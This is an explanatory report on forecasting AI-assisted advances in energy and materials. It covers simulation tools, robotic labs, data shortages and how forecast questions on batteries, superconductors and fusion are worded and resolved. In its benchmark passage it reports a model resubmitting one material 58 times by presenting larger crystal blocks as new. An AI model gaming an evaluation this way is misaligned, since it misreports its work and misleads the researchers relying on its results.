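# Forecasting when AI-assisted science will deliver useful advances in energy and materials

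## How AI is used in energy and materials research

Energy and materials research is the search for substances and machines that generate, store or carry energy better than existing ones. Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) at nearly every step, including to calculate how atoms behave, propose new compounds, choose the next experiment and direct the robots that perform it. Many people have forecast when this work will yield a materially useful advance, meaning a material, design or control method in real use that measurably improves cost, performance or energy output. Judging these forecasts requires some knowledge of what each tool does and its limits.

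A better solar material would turn more sunlight into electricity, cost less, or last longer. A better battery material would store more energy in the same weight, charge faster, or replace a scarce metal with a common one. Superconductors carry current without losing energy as heat, but those in practical use need strong cooling. One that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure would make powerful magnets cheaper to run and could carry electricity over long distances with almost no loss. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. A fusion machine that kept running and produced far more energy than it consumed would supply steady electricity without carbon emissions.

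In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), a vice president at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, argues that next-generation solar panels, better rechargeable batteries and room-temperature superconductors all depend on materials that nobody has found yet. Fusion needs new materials too, but researchers also use AI to control fusion machines. The software reads a machine's sensors and adjusts the magnetic fields that hold the hot gas, or plasma, in place.

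### The tools, in the order a project uses them

A project usually begins with a calculation. The properties of a solid follow from the quantum mechanics of its electrons. Physicists know the equations, but solving them exactly for more than a handful of atoms takes too much computing time. The standard approximation is density functional theory (DFT). It works with the density of electrons at each point in space rather than tracking every electron separately, and it uses an approximate formula for the part of the energy that comes from electrons affecting one another. The researcher enters the type and position of each atom, and the program returns the energy of that arrangement and the forces on the atoms. From these, the researcher can estimate how stiff the crystal is and whether it would tend to break down into competing compounds.

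The weak point is the approximate formula, which physicists have written in many versions that disagree. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes such approximations as often the main source of disagreement between simulation and experiment. A standard DFT calculation also describes an ideal crystal, without the flaws of a real sample, and doesn't show how to make it. The calculations are also slow. Heather Kulik, a professor of chemical engineering at MIT, says a single one takes anywhere from hours to weeks, according to *Why There Is No AlphaFold for Materials* (2026), a written summary of a March 2026 podcast interview.

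To build a machine-learned potential, developers train a neural network on a large collection of DFT results. The network then predicts the energy and forces for new arrangements of atoms far faster than DFT can. A computer can use those forces to move the atoms forward in tiny time steps, simulating processes such as melting or the movement of lithium through a battery. The newest "universal" potentials cover most of chemistry with one model. But they predict little besides energies and forces, so they do not directly show which colors of light a solar material absorbs or whether a metal superconducts.

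Researchers have disagreed about how much faster machine-learned potentials run than density functional theory (DFT). In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) doubt that a potential is worth using unless it is ten times as fast as the most efficient DFT. Kulik complained in March that some celebrated models were only about five times as fast as DFT, and that simulated molecules sometimes fell apart. The complaint about speed was soon outdated. In August, *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) presented a model that comes close to the accuracy of established learned potentials at about a hundred times their speed.

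The models' accuracy is less consistent. Those in *ILMlip* (2026), which date from November, are typical of the current field. One predicts the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 degrees Celsius, but the densities of molten alkali chlorides come out 11 to 18 percent too low. A worse problem arises with batteries, where a lithium ion must cross an energy barrier to hop from one site to the next. Creed and colleagues cite tests in which the error on such barriers reached 0.74 electronvolts (a unit of energy used at the scale of single atoms), although the error on the energy itself was only 0.008 electronvolts. Hopping slows exponentially as the barrier rises, so at room temperature an error of 0.74 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of more than a trillion. These errors arise because the training data consists mostly of atoms at or near their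 resting positions, while an ion at the top of a barrier is far from its resting position. Newer datasets include deliberately distorted crystals, which has partly fixed the problem.

A learned potential also reproduces the errors of the DFT calculations it was trained on. Kellner and colleagues trained five potentials on five versions of DFT and weighted them to match measurements on 222 molecules and 44 solids. If the reweighted models disagree about a new material, the user knows that the prediction may be unreliable. Few potentials in use provide such a warning. On a set of 21 liquids, from water to molten iron, the method matched experiment as well as the best available version of DFT.

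Generative models propose arrangements of atoms, which researchers otherwise have to supply. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (Chen, Christakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading kind, the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a structure remains. With one such model, MatterGen, the user enters the desired chemical, mechanical or electronic properties and receives new crystal structures. Another approach, which Google DeepMind used with GNoME, is to produce enormous numbers of variants and keep those that a learned model predicts to be stable. Both approaches produce candidates, which are materials that a computer has proposed but nobody has yet made or tested. A candidate can have an attractively low energy and still be impossible to make because no known reaction produces that arrangement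 of atoms.

Candidates soon outnumber the tests researchers can run, so the order of testing matters. In active learning, a statistical model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of every untried test, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The software picks the test that looks most informative, adds the result to the data and repeats. Bayesian optimization, a common related method, balances the chance of a good result against the chance of learning something. The savings grow with the number of requirements a material must meet. Kulik's group is looking for porous crystals that capture carbon dioxide from air and meet seven requirements at once. According to the interview summary, active learning gives a 100- to 1,000-fold saving over brute-force search for each requirement added, though this comparison overstates the practical benefit because no chemist would search seven dimensions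 by brute force. Active learning also cannot find anything outside the range of options people gave it.

In a self-driving laboratory, software is given ingredients and a goal and chooses which tests to run. Robots then mix, heat and measure the samples and send the results back to the software. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, built one in Berkeley to make solid lithium conductors for batteries. It operates inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox because air would spoil the conductors. The robots need about 19 minutes to dispense the powders for a sample, 20 to mix them, and 37 to grind the product and prepare it for X-rays. Heating takes 21 hours and the two furnaces hold six samples each, so the laboratory can process at most about 14 samples a day. People still seal the X-ray samples by hand.

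The team made 352 samples. Of the first 75 that the AI proposed, one (1.33 percent) had both the right crystal structure and good conductivity, compared with four (5.33 percent) of the last 75. The success rate rose, but three extra successes are weak evidence of how fast such laboratories improve.

Older robotic laboratories are also fast but dependent on people. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that A-Lab, the Berkeley group's first robotic laboratory, runs experiments roughly 100 times faster than a human researcher, but emails a graduate student when a rack jams, even at night. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026), a chemical engineer at MIT, calls the best of these facilities "fenced-in explorers" because they are quick and reliable within a space that people have defined. Coley adds that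 even a successful reaction can give an ambiguous result. Tests on a day-old sample also don't show whether the material will last ten years on a roof.

The last tool is the language-model agent, a model of the kind behind ChatGPT that can also run other programs. A researcher gives it a goal in words, and it plans, launches simulations or experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that carry out complex simulations from start to finish. In the Berkeley glovebox, one agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for unusual results and proposed explanations to test. Other agents looked for patterns across all samples, later working with a shortlist of 40 compositions from Bayesian optimization. *MIND* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle of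 hypothesis, test and debate without a laboratory. Its test is a learned potential, which approximates quantum-mechanical calculations that are themselves approximate, so a hypothesis that passes has not yet been checked against a real material.

For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven general-purpose models, working alone, to find an electrical insulator that conducts heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. The models proposed more than 500 previously unknown materials that passed the computational tests. The company also asked for a recipe for making each one. A language model graded the recipes against criteria written by thin-film specialists, and only one looked worth trying. Of Claude Opus 5's recipes, 96 percent had flaws so serious that a reviewer would not attempt them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times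 by presenting larger blocks of the crystal as new. OpenAI has since replaced the best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, with stronger models, so the recipe score may already be out of date. Proposing a material is probably still easier than working out how to make it.

### Checking by proof and checking by experiment

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where it has made progress on problems that had been open for decades. It has not yet delivered a better battery, in large part because a new material is slower and more expensive to test than a proof. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts, keep those that pass and learn from the failures without waiting for anyone. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with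 medicine, where each laboratory test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

In materials research, as in medicine, AI proposes more candidates than a laboratory can quickly test. Kohli counts 380,000 GNoME candidates as stable enough to be of interest. At 14 samples a day, a laboratory with the capacity of the Berkeley glovebox would need about 75 years to attempt each one once.

Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics than to laboratory work. Its calculations start from stated equations, and a second derivation or a numerical check can confirm the answer. A chemist making a material does not know all the conditions that affect the result, such as impurities in the powder, boundaries between the grains, and unwanted compounds that form during heating. A correct derivation about an ideal crystal can therefore be a wrong prediction about a real sample. Better theory helps with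 the computational steps by making DFT more accurate or interatomic potentials faster, but the later steps still have to be done.

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, later co-founded Periodic Labs on the basis of this distinction. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview published in October, sets his argument beside OpenAI's release, days earlier, of 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with Lean proofs. Fedus similarly attributes AI's early success in programming to a model's ability to test its code and try again when it fails. In materials, he argues, even a superintelligent system that had read everything and run every simulation would have only a list of hypotheses, and someone would still have to do the experiment to find out which one is true.

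### The shortage of materials data

A model that has learned enough from past experiments might need few new ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, is a similar case. It learned from structures that biologists had measured over decades. Kohli says the problem suited AI because it had a vast space to search, a clear measure of success, and plenty of experimental data.

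Materials research lacks the data AI needs, and Fedus gives three reasons. Published measurements are so noisy that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Recipes are incomplete, and a phrase such as "we synthesized this material" can leave out more than a million choices. Scientists also rarely publish failures, so a model trained on the literature learns almost entirely from successes. a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* gives an example of the noise. Reported values for formation enthalpy, the heat a compound releases or absorbs as it forms from its elements, vary so much that models trained on them predict poorly. The firm has invested in Periodic Labs and so has an incentive to stress the problem, but academic researchers report it too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* that high-quality datasets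 are far scarcer in materials than in many other fields.

Kulik's objection is about more than the quantity of data. In Latent Space's *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"*, the notes to the March interview, Kulik observes that proteins are built from only twenty amino acids, so a model can plausibly learn the whole range. In materials, each element brings new kinds of bonding, and what a model learns about one element carries over poorly to the next. The largest datasets come from DFT and so contain its errors. The accurate ones cover familiar compounds. As Kulik puts it, "We have really good datasets for really boring chemistry." Kulik's group has also extracted data from published papers and found values in the text that contradict the accompanying graphs.

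Kulik tests each new language model by asking it to design a ligand (a molecule that attaches to a metal atom) with exactly 22 atoms other than hydrogen. None had passed at the time of the interview. When the hosts tried the test three months later, Claude and ChatGPT both passed if the molecule was meant to bind a protein but failed if it was meant to form part of a porous crystal.

### The case that the gap will close

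The optimists accept most of these facts but expect them to change. A laboratory can record its own failures and full recipes, which the literature lacks, and Periodic Labs does this. According to Fedus, its scientists disliked wearing cameras at work, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Its small laboratory soon produced more data than the staff could interpret. In September 2026 the company introduced Neon, a model that interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which researchers usually use to identify the crystals in a powder. Neon beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark.

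There is also evidence that knowledge can transfer. Creed and colleagues point to a potential trained on crystals near rest that simulated liquids and interfaces without breaking down, though its training gave little reason to expect this. They also cite models trained on a dataset of 400,000 structures that were as good as, or better than, models trained on a collection 250 times larger. If well-chosen data can replace a much larger amount of ordinary data, the shortage may be easier to fix than it appears from the raw counts. Despite scarce data, Kulik's own group used AI to pick out a polymer design that laboratory chemists would not have tried, and the resulting polymer was four times tougher than conventional ones.

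Coley imagines a time when ordinary scientists request a physical experiment much as they now request a long simulation. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, told Sisson, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them."

The optimists already seem to be right about calculation and the choice of experiments. The evidence on making and testing materials still comes from a few small campaigns, and better AI would not remove some of the delay. More furnaces would let the Berkeley laboratory heat more samples at once, but each result would still arrive 21 hours after the decision to run the experiment, and a durability test can take years. A forecaster does better to estimate how soon AI will supply good candidates with workable recipes, and separately how long the physical work will take after that.

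### Terms that forecasters use

A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar things happened in the past. If 2 of 40 comparable announcements led to a product within ten years, the base rate is 5 percent. The median is the middle forecast of a group, with as many forecasts above it as below. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the forecasts. If it runs from 2031 to 2045, a quarter of the group expects a date before 2031 and a quarter expects one after 2045. A superforecaster is a person with a record of highly accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

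## Turning a vague prediction into a question that can be settled

The prediction "AI will transform energy" can't be scored, because it has no deadline and "transform" could mean almost anything. In 2035 an optimist might point to a record on a fusion machine and a skeptic to an unchanged electricity bill, and both could claim to be right. Even AI's own electricity use could count as transforming energy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 339 experts, whose median forecast is that AI will use 7 percent of US electricity by 2030, which would strain the power grid without improving batteries.

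A prediction can have a deadline and still be too vague to settle. Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, has a question called *Will there be a significant breakthrough in nuclear fusion technology*, with a deadline of the end of 2030. Its criteria include "substantial progress" on containing the plasma and a "notable increase" in funding or collaboration, so two honest judges could reach opposite answers.

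One question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a similar weakness. In December 2030, panelists will choose which of three descriptions best matches AI's progress. The moderate description includes rapid advances in solar-cell chemistries or fusion-reactor components, and the fastest includes "materials that revolutionize energy storage." But the same descriptions also cover novels, robotaxis and household robots, so we will learn little about energy storage from the panelists' choice.

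A usable question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. These consist of a threshold, a deadline, a named source and a rule for disputes. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says that without them "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions."

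### Five milestones

A new material passes five milestones on its way to use. Fusion has roughly equivalent steps, but the product is a machine.

| | New material | Fusion machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Proposed:** a computer has produced a candidate | **Design:** someone has specified a magnet, a reactor or a control program |
| 2 | **Made and measured:** a laboratory has a sample and has tested its properties | **Simulation:** software predicts how the plasma will behave |
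| 3 | **Better in a working device:** it beats the existing option inside a real battery, solar cell or magnet | **Test on an existing device:** the design or program works on a real plasma |
| 4 | **Durable at pilot scale:** a small production line makes it, and it lasts | **Record performance:** a machine beats all earlier ones on a stated measure |
| 5 | **In use at scale:** customers rely on it | **Power delivered:** a plant sends out more electricity than it draws |

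The GNoME candidates are at the first milestone, and the best lithium conductors from the Berkeley glovebox have reached the second. In fusion, how quickly an advance reaches the early milestones depends on what AI contributed. A control program can reach the third milestone in an existing machine, but somebody has to build a new reactor before testing its plasma.

### When an advance counts as AI-assisted

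A broad test is whether anyone used AI along the way. LEAP used an even broader one when it asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A paper qualifies if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords, as about 2 percent of materials science papers did in 2022. The count is easy to do, but the researchers who devised it have not published their list, which makes it harder to repeat. It also includes papers that only criticize AI, and leaves out papers that relied on AI without mentioning it in the abstract. One forecaster quoted in Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) expects scientists to take AI for granted, as they do computers, and stop mentioning it, which could make the share fall even as more of them use AI.

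A paper that mentions AI may not have used it. In the physical sciences and engineering, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found more papers with AI terms in their abstracts than papers that applied AI. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) looked only at foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The share of publications that used or customized one grew from 0.06 to 1.5 percent, while the share that mentioned one only as background grew from 0.19 to 2.5 percent. The models that materials scientists used were 5.8 years old on average. If that lag persists, even a perfect count of their AI use in 2030 would mostly reflect models from around 2024, and it wouldn't show whether any of the resulting materials worked.

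LEAP applied the broad test to products in a question about AI-discovered drugs. A drug counts if its maker's account of the discovery mentions at least one significant use of AI, and outside experts vote on unclear cases. This leaves much of the decision to companies, which may exaggerate their use of AI to impress investors or omit it to keep their methods secret. One forecaster asked whether Bayesian methods count as AI. The same doubt would arise in materials, where researchers often use Bayesian optimization to choose experiments. Once every laboratory uses AI for something, nearly every new material will pass the test.

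A stricter, counterfactual test counts a result as an AI-assisted advance if it would probably have come later, or not at all, without a machine-learning system. The word "later" matters because people might eventually reach the same result without AI. The Manifold market *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* originally required a breakthrough that would never have occurred without AI. A trader objected that people might get there eventually by other means, and the creator added "on this timescale." The creator also ruled that a room-temperature superconductor would not count unless it overturned scientists' understanding of superconductivity, so someone who bet on AI finding one could have lost even if AI did.

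An origin test requires that AI proposed the material first. Dated records make this easy to check, but a material can pass even if AI played no part in its development. Suppose a chemist who uses no AI and has never seen the GNoME list makes a compound that is on it, and the compound ends up in millions of batteries. It would pass the origin test but fail the broad and counterfactual tests. With 380,000 candidates on the list, such coincidences are likely.

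Now suppose chemists write down 2,000 familiar salts, a machine-learned potential ranks them, and the team finds the best one in a month instead of eight years. The discovery passes the broad and counterfactual tests but fails the origin test, because people named the salt first. The counterfactual test gives the sensible answer in both cases, but applying it requires judgment, because nobody can rerun history without the AI.

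LEAP left that judgment to a panel of five mathematicians when it asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The panel would vote on whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." The wording has no time limit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speed-up, while those who gave low ones tended to read the phrase more strictly.

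Attribution turned out to be the easier part. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. Attribution will rarely be so clear in a materials project, where people choose the ingredients and repair the robots.

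The harder part was the source for settling the question. LEAP's answer is Yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, reports that a solution has been found. Under its rules, the institute will consider a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed, and it has won general acceptance. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on December 4, the institute called the November announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance" and defended its "unhurried" evaluation.

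Neither proof can complete the two-year wait before late 2028. LEAP's question for the end of 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve No, although AI solved both problems in 2026. A generous reader might argue that the December statement counts as a report of a solution, since the criteria do not require a prize. Mayland, who had read the prize rules, put the 2027 probability at 2 percent. Question writers can avoid this problem by requiring the event to happen before the deadline and giving the source extra time to confirm it.

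### When an advance counts as useful

Batteries are a good place to compare thresholds of usefulness, because forecasters have written questions of nearly every kind about them.

A new technology can usually meet a performance threshold before any other kind. Manifold's *Will a new solid-state battery with an energy density exceeding 400 Wh/kg* required the commercial release of a solid-state battery (one with a solid between its electrodes instead of the usual liquid) that stores more than 400 watt-hours per kilogram. Anyone with a scale and a meter can check the number. But a battery could reach it and still cost too much for a car, or wear out after a hundred charges.

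Sales show that somebody wanted the product, although a single sale proves little. A Yes in Manifold's *Donut Battery powered car delivered by EOY 2030?* requires any one of 19 listed automakers to deliver one road-legal car with a particular company's battery to a retail customer. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2028, how many original equipment manufacturers* (2025) has a lower bar because it counts manufacturers that have announced a specific production model with a solid-state battery. Announcements are easy to count, but a company can announce a car years before it sells one.

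Capacity thresholds measure scale directly. A Manifold question on batteries made with LLZO, a ceramic that conducts lithium ions, requires, by the end of 2029, both documented vehicle deliveries and production of at least 1 gigawatt-hour a year, enough for roughly 13,000 cars with 75-kilowatt-hour packs. The criteria exclude pilot production, which separates the fourth milestone from the fifth. They also exclude batteries based on sulfides, a rival family of solid conductors. The answer would be No even if sulfide batteries took the whole market, so this is a poor question for anyone who cares about solid-state batteries in general.

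Cost comes closest to what buyers care about. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, *EV battery storage costs* asked when the average battery price would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 dollars. The price had fallen from $1,160 in 2010 to $174 in 2018. The criteria name one annual survey as the source and explain how to estimate a date between two surveys. If the survey ends or its estimates of past prices change by more than 25 percent, the question resolves as ambiguous. The wording is careful, but the question measures progress in batteries without testing whether AI contributed, since cheaper lithium or larger factories would also lower the price.

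Manifold's *Which of the following breakthroughs will Deepmind achieve by 2030?* names an AI developer and requires the material to be on the market and in use. One answer lumps together a room-temperature superconductor, "highly efficient" solar cells and an ultra-strong lightweight material. A trader pointed out that solar cells 10 percent better than the best existing ones would be impressive but would matter far less than the superconductor. The creator replied that nobody would commercialize a small improvement. The trader answered, correctly, that "iterative improvements get patented and commercialized all the time." A stated percentage would have avoided the argument. The best wording for a question about a materially useful advance usually combines a measured improvement with a minimum quantity in use.

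### Superconductors and fusion

Two Metaculus questions about superconductors seem to be easier and harder versions of the same question. The discovery question, copied in Manifold's *Will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved before 2030?*, requires a material that superconducts between -5 and 105 degrees Celsius at 0.8 to 1.2 atmospheres. One paper and one credible replication in a reputable journal are enough. The question doesn't require anyone to make a wire or use AI. The commercial question, copied in Manifold's *Will a room-temperature and ambient-pressure superconductor be used in a commercial application*, requires a fully functional product, so use in testing or development doesn't count.

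However, the commercial question also requires the material to work at 20 degrees or higher, and it allows pressures of up to 2 atmospheres. A material that works only below 10 degrees could settle the discovery question but would never qualify for the commercial one, however widely it sold. One that needs 1.5 atmospheres could be on sale without counting as discovered. Anyone who compares the two forecasts to estimate the delay between discovery and use would therefore be comparing different materials. People could also disagree about what counts as "reputable". A Good Judgment Open question on LK-99, which was claimed in 2023 to be a room-temperature superconductor, instead defined a major journal by a minimum score in a public ranking.

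The vocabulary of fusion can make a forecasting question hard to settle. The Metaculus question *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) seemed to have a clear end point. In December 2022, the US National Ignition Facility got more energy out of an experiment than its lasers had put in, though *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) describes the result as still far from practical power. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" that month.

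A ratio is safer than a word like "ignition" if the question defines both the numerator and the denominator. Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. Proxima Fusion, a company developing a fusion plant, distinguishes this from engineering gain, which also includes the power that the magnets, refrigeration and cooling systems use. A machine can therefore have a Q well above 1 and still use more electricity than it produces. Even a plant that produces net electricity could lose money. Physics World reports a proposal for an "economic Q," the capital a plant earns divided by the capital spent on it, which would have to exceed 1 for the plant to be viable.

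### One claim, three questions

Take the claim "AI will crack fusion." It could become the following three questions, all with a deadline of December 31, 2040.

| | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | A machine that confines plasma with magnets reaches a Q of at least 5 | A peer-reviewed paper, with an outside team's check of the measurements |
| B | A fusion plant sends out more electricity than it draws over 24 consecutive hours | Meter readings at the plant boundary, confirmed by the grid operator |
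| C | Fusion supplies at least 0.1 percent of the world's primary energy in a calendar year | International Energy Agency statistics, using a counting method fixed in advance |

The 24 hours in B matter because a plant's own demand varies, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fifth step on the path to fusion energy* points out. It adds that an electricity meter is in many ways simpler to read than a plasma's performance.

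Each question also needs a test of whether AI sped up the result. Five fusion physicists with no stake in the project, named before forecasting begins, would vote on whether the result would probably have come at least two years later without machine learning. If the AI's contribution was a control program, they could ask the operators to run the same plasma with and without it, a kind of evidence that chemists rarely have. The panel would also settle disputes about the source by majority vote. The event must happen by the deadline, but the panel can consider evidence that arrives by the end of 2042. If there is still no majority for Yes by then, the answer is No.

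Metaculus has similar questions that do not mention AI, and their forecast dates get much later as the threshold rises. Around September 2025, the medians listed beside Mati_Roy's question were July 2037 for a Q of at least 5 and July 2051 for fusion supplying 0.1 percent of primary energy. The question closest to B had a median of October 2043 and asked about a machine whose fusion energy at least equals all the electricity the facility draws. B should come later, because turning heat into electricity wastes more than half of the heat. An older median for Metaculus' *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* was 2078.

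These forecasters put the chance of A by the end of 2040 above 50 percent and the chance of B below 50 percent. They gave C about a 25 percent chance, since the lower quartile for 0.1 percent was August 2040. The forecasts predate the AI advances of 2026, so the gaps between the forecast dates are more informative than the dates themselves.

The gaps can also expose mistakes. In late 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility* had a median of December 2040, almost three years before the date for facility-wide energy balance, which such a plant would normally have to achieve first. Different people answered the two questions at different times, 246 for one and 32 for the other. A forecaster who answers A, B and C together is more likely to notice when a harder threshold has an earlier date.

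Adding the AI test can only lower the probabilities. A forecaster who gives A a 60 percent chance and thinks the panel would credit AI in half of those cases should answer 30 percent.

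## What experts, markets, companies and governments now predict

Most open forecasts about AI and science concern how widely scientists will use it, how capable it will become, or how productive research will be. Few name a material, a device or a power plant, and the fusion forecasts that name one rarely mention AI. Anyone who wants a date for a better battery has to infer it from these forecasts. The inference depends on how the forecasters reached their numbers and what they stand to gain from them.

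### Expert panels

LEAP began in June 2025 and plans to survey its experts every month for three years. On many questions, each expert gives a median, a low figure that the outcome has a 25 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. Experts also write down their reasons. Murphy and colleagues found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

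The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel know more about AI than about laboratory work. The institute counts 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy, but lists no group of materials scientists or fusion physicists.

The second wave, on AI in science, surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public from August 18 to September 15, 2025. One question asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, using the keyword count described above. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected the share to rise from 3 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent, while the public expected about 21 percent. For materials science, which started at 2 percent, the experts' forecast is a fifteenfold rise in eight years.

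The middle half of the experts gave median forecasts between 15 and 50 percent. A tenth expected less than 10 percent, and another tenth expected more than 70 percent. These figures measure only the disagreement among experts. Each expert was also uncertain about their own forecast, and across LEAP's questions that uncertainty accounts for about half of the total spread. The range of plausible outcomes is therefore wider than 15 to 50 percent.

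The keyword count comes from *Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024), which examined roughly 80 million papers in 20 fields. The number of AI-engaged papers grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, or 7 percent a year. A tenfold rise in eight years would be 33 percent a year. Much of the earlier growth came after 2015, so the acceleration would be less sharp than the difference between these two rates. Several panelists with high forecasts made this point and added that the share must have risen a lot between 2022 and the survey.

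The optimists argued that AI suits materials science because the field has a fixed set of elements and an enormous number of combinations. They also expected companies to pay for faster discovery. One panelist with a low forecast doubted that the field would benefit much without new ways of collecting data that AI can use. This is close to Kulik's complaint about existing datasets.

The count measures use and not usefulness, so materials science could reach 30 percent by 2030 without a single new battery on the market.

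LEAP's experts expected about 30 percent of medical papers to be AI-engaged in 2030, but they expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in only 5 percent of the sales of recently approved US drugs that year. For 2040, the experts expected that share of sales to be 25 percent, superforecasters 45 percent and the public 15 percent. Much of the delay comes from clinical trials, since a paper counts as soon as it appears, whereas the average drug takes 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval. A battery doesn't need that kind of approval, but it does need durability tests and a factory, so materials probably face a similar delay, though of a different length.

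LEAP's first wave came closest to a forecast about energy, with a question about three levels of AI progress. The average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress, which includes revolutionary energy storage, and 28 percent to "slow." The remaining 49 percent went to "moderate," in which inventions are improvements rather than revolutions.

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question asks what percentage of panelists will choose each description. The first number is therefore a forecast that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid", not a 23 percent chance of revolutionary batteries. Someone certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" and 60 percent "moderate" should answer 23 for "rapid", even though they see no chance of it being the most popular choice. The descriptions also concern what AI is able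 to do, so "rapid" could be the right answer before anyone has built such a battery.

The later waves covered other subjects, including robotics, security, the economy and major risks. The tenth, in June and July 2026, was about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists that wave's subjects as deaths from disease, life expectancy, economic growth, life satisfaction and what AI is worth to its users. The list does not include energy or materials.

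The 2025 forecasts would probably be higher if LEAP repeated the survey now. In the spring of 2026 it asked again how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rating rose by 0.20 points among experts who answered both times and by 0.39 among superforecasters. That autumn, AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts had given a 10 percent chance that it would solve even one by 2027.

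### Markets and open platforms

On Metaculus, users compete for points and reputation by entering a probability or a range of dates. The site combines their answers, giving recent ones more weight. On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a 30 percent chance, and a trader who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

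The Metaculus fusion medians given earlier are still useful as a rough guide to how long fusion will take to get from a very good experiment to a small but real contribution. The crowd's median dates for a Q of at least 5 and for 0.1 percent of the world's primary energy are 14 years apart. But forecasters could agree on both dates and still disagree about whether AI will do most of the work or none of it.

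Market prices are harder to interpret when the event is unlikely and the deadline is far away, as with a room-temperature superconductor by 2030. Suppose a Yes share costs 5 cents with four years to go, and a trader knows that the true chance is 1 percent. The trader can buy No for 95 cents and will almost certainly collect $1, a gain of about 5 percent over four years. A savings account paying 4 percent a year would return 17 percent. Unless the market pays interest, the trader has little reason to correct the price. A price of 5 cents could therefore reflect a 5 percent chance or a much smaller one. Play-money markets have a similar problem, because traders can use the same stake on bets that settle sooner.

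Crowd forecasts generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, so events given a 70 percent chance occurred about 70 percent of the time, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts looked from hours to years ahead, so the study gives little reason to trust a predicted date in 2051.

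### Trend extrapolation

Another method is to measure how fast something has been growing and assume the growth will continue. Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, applies this method to AI and scientific research.

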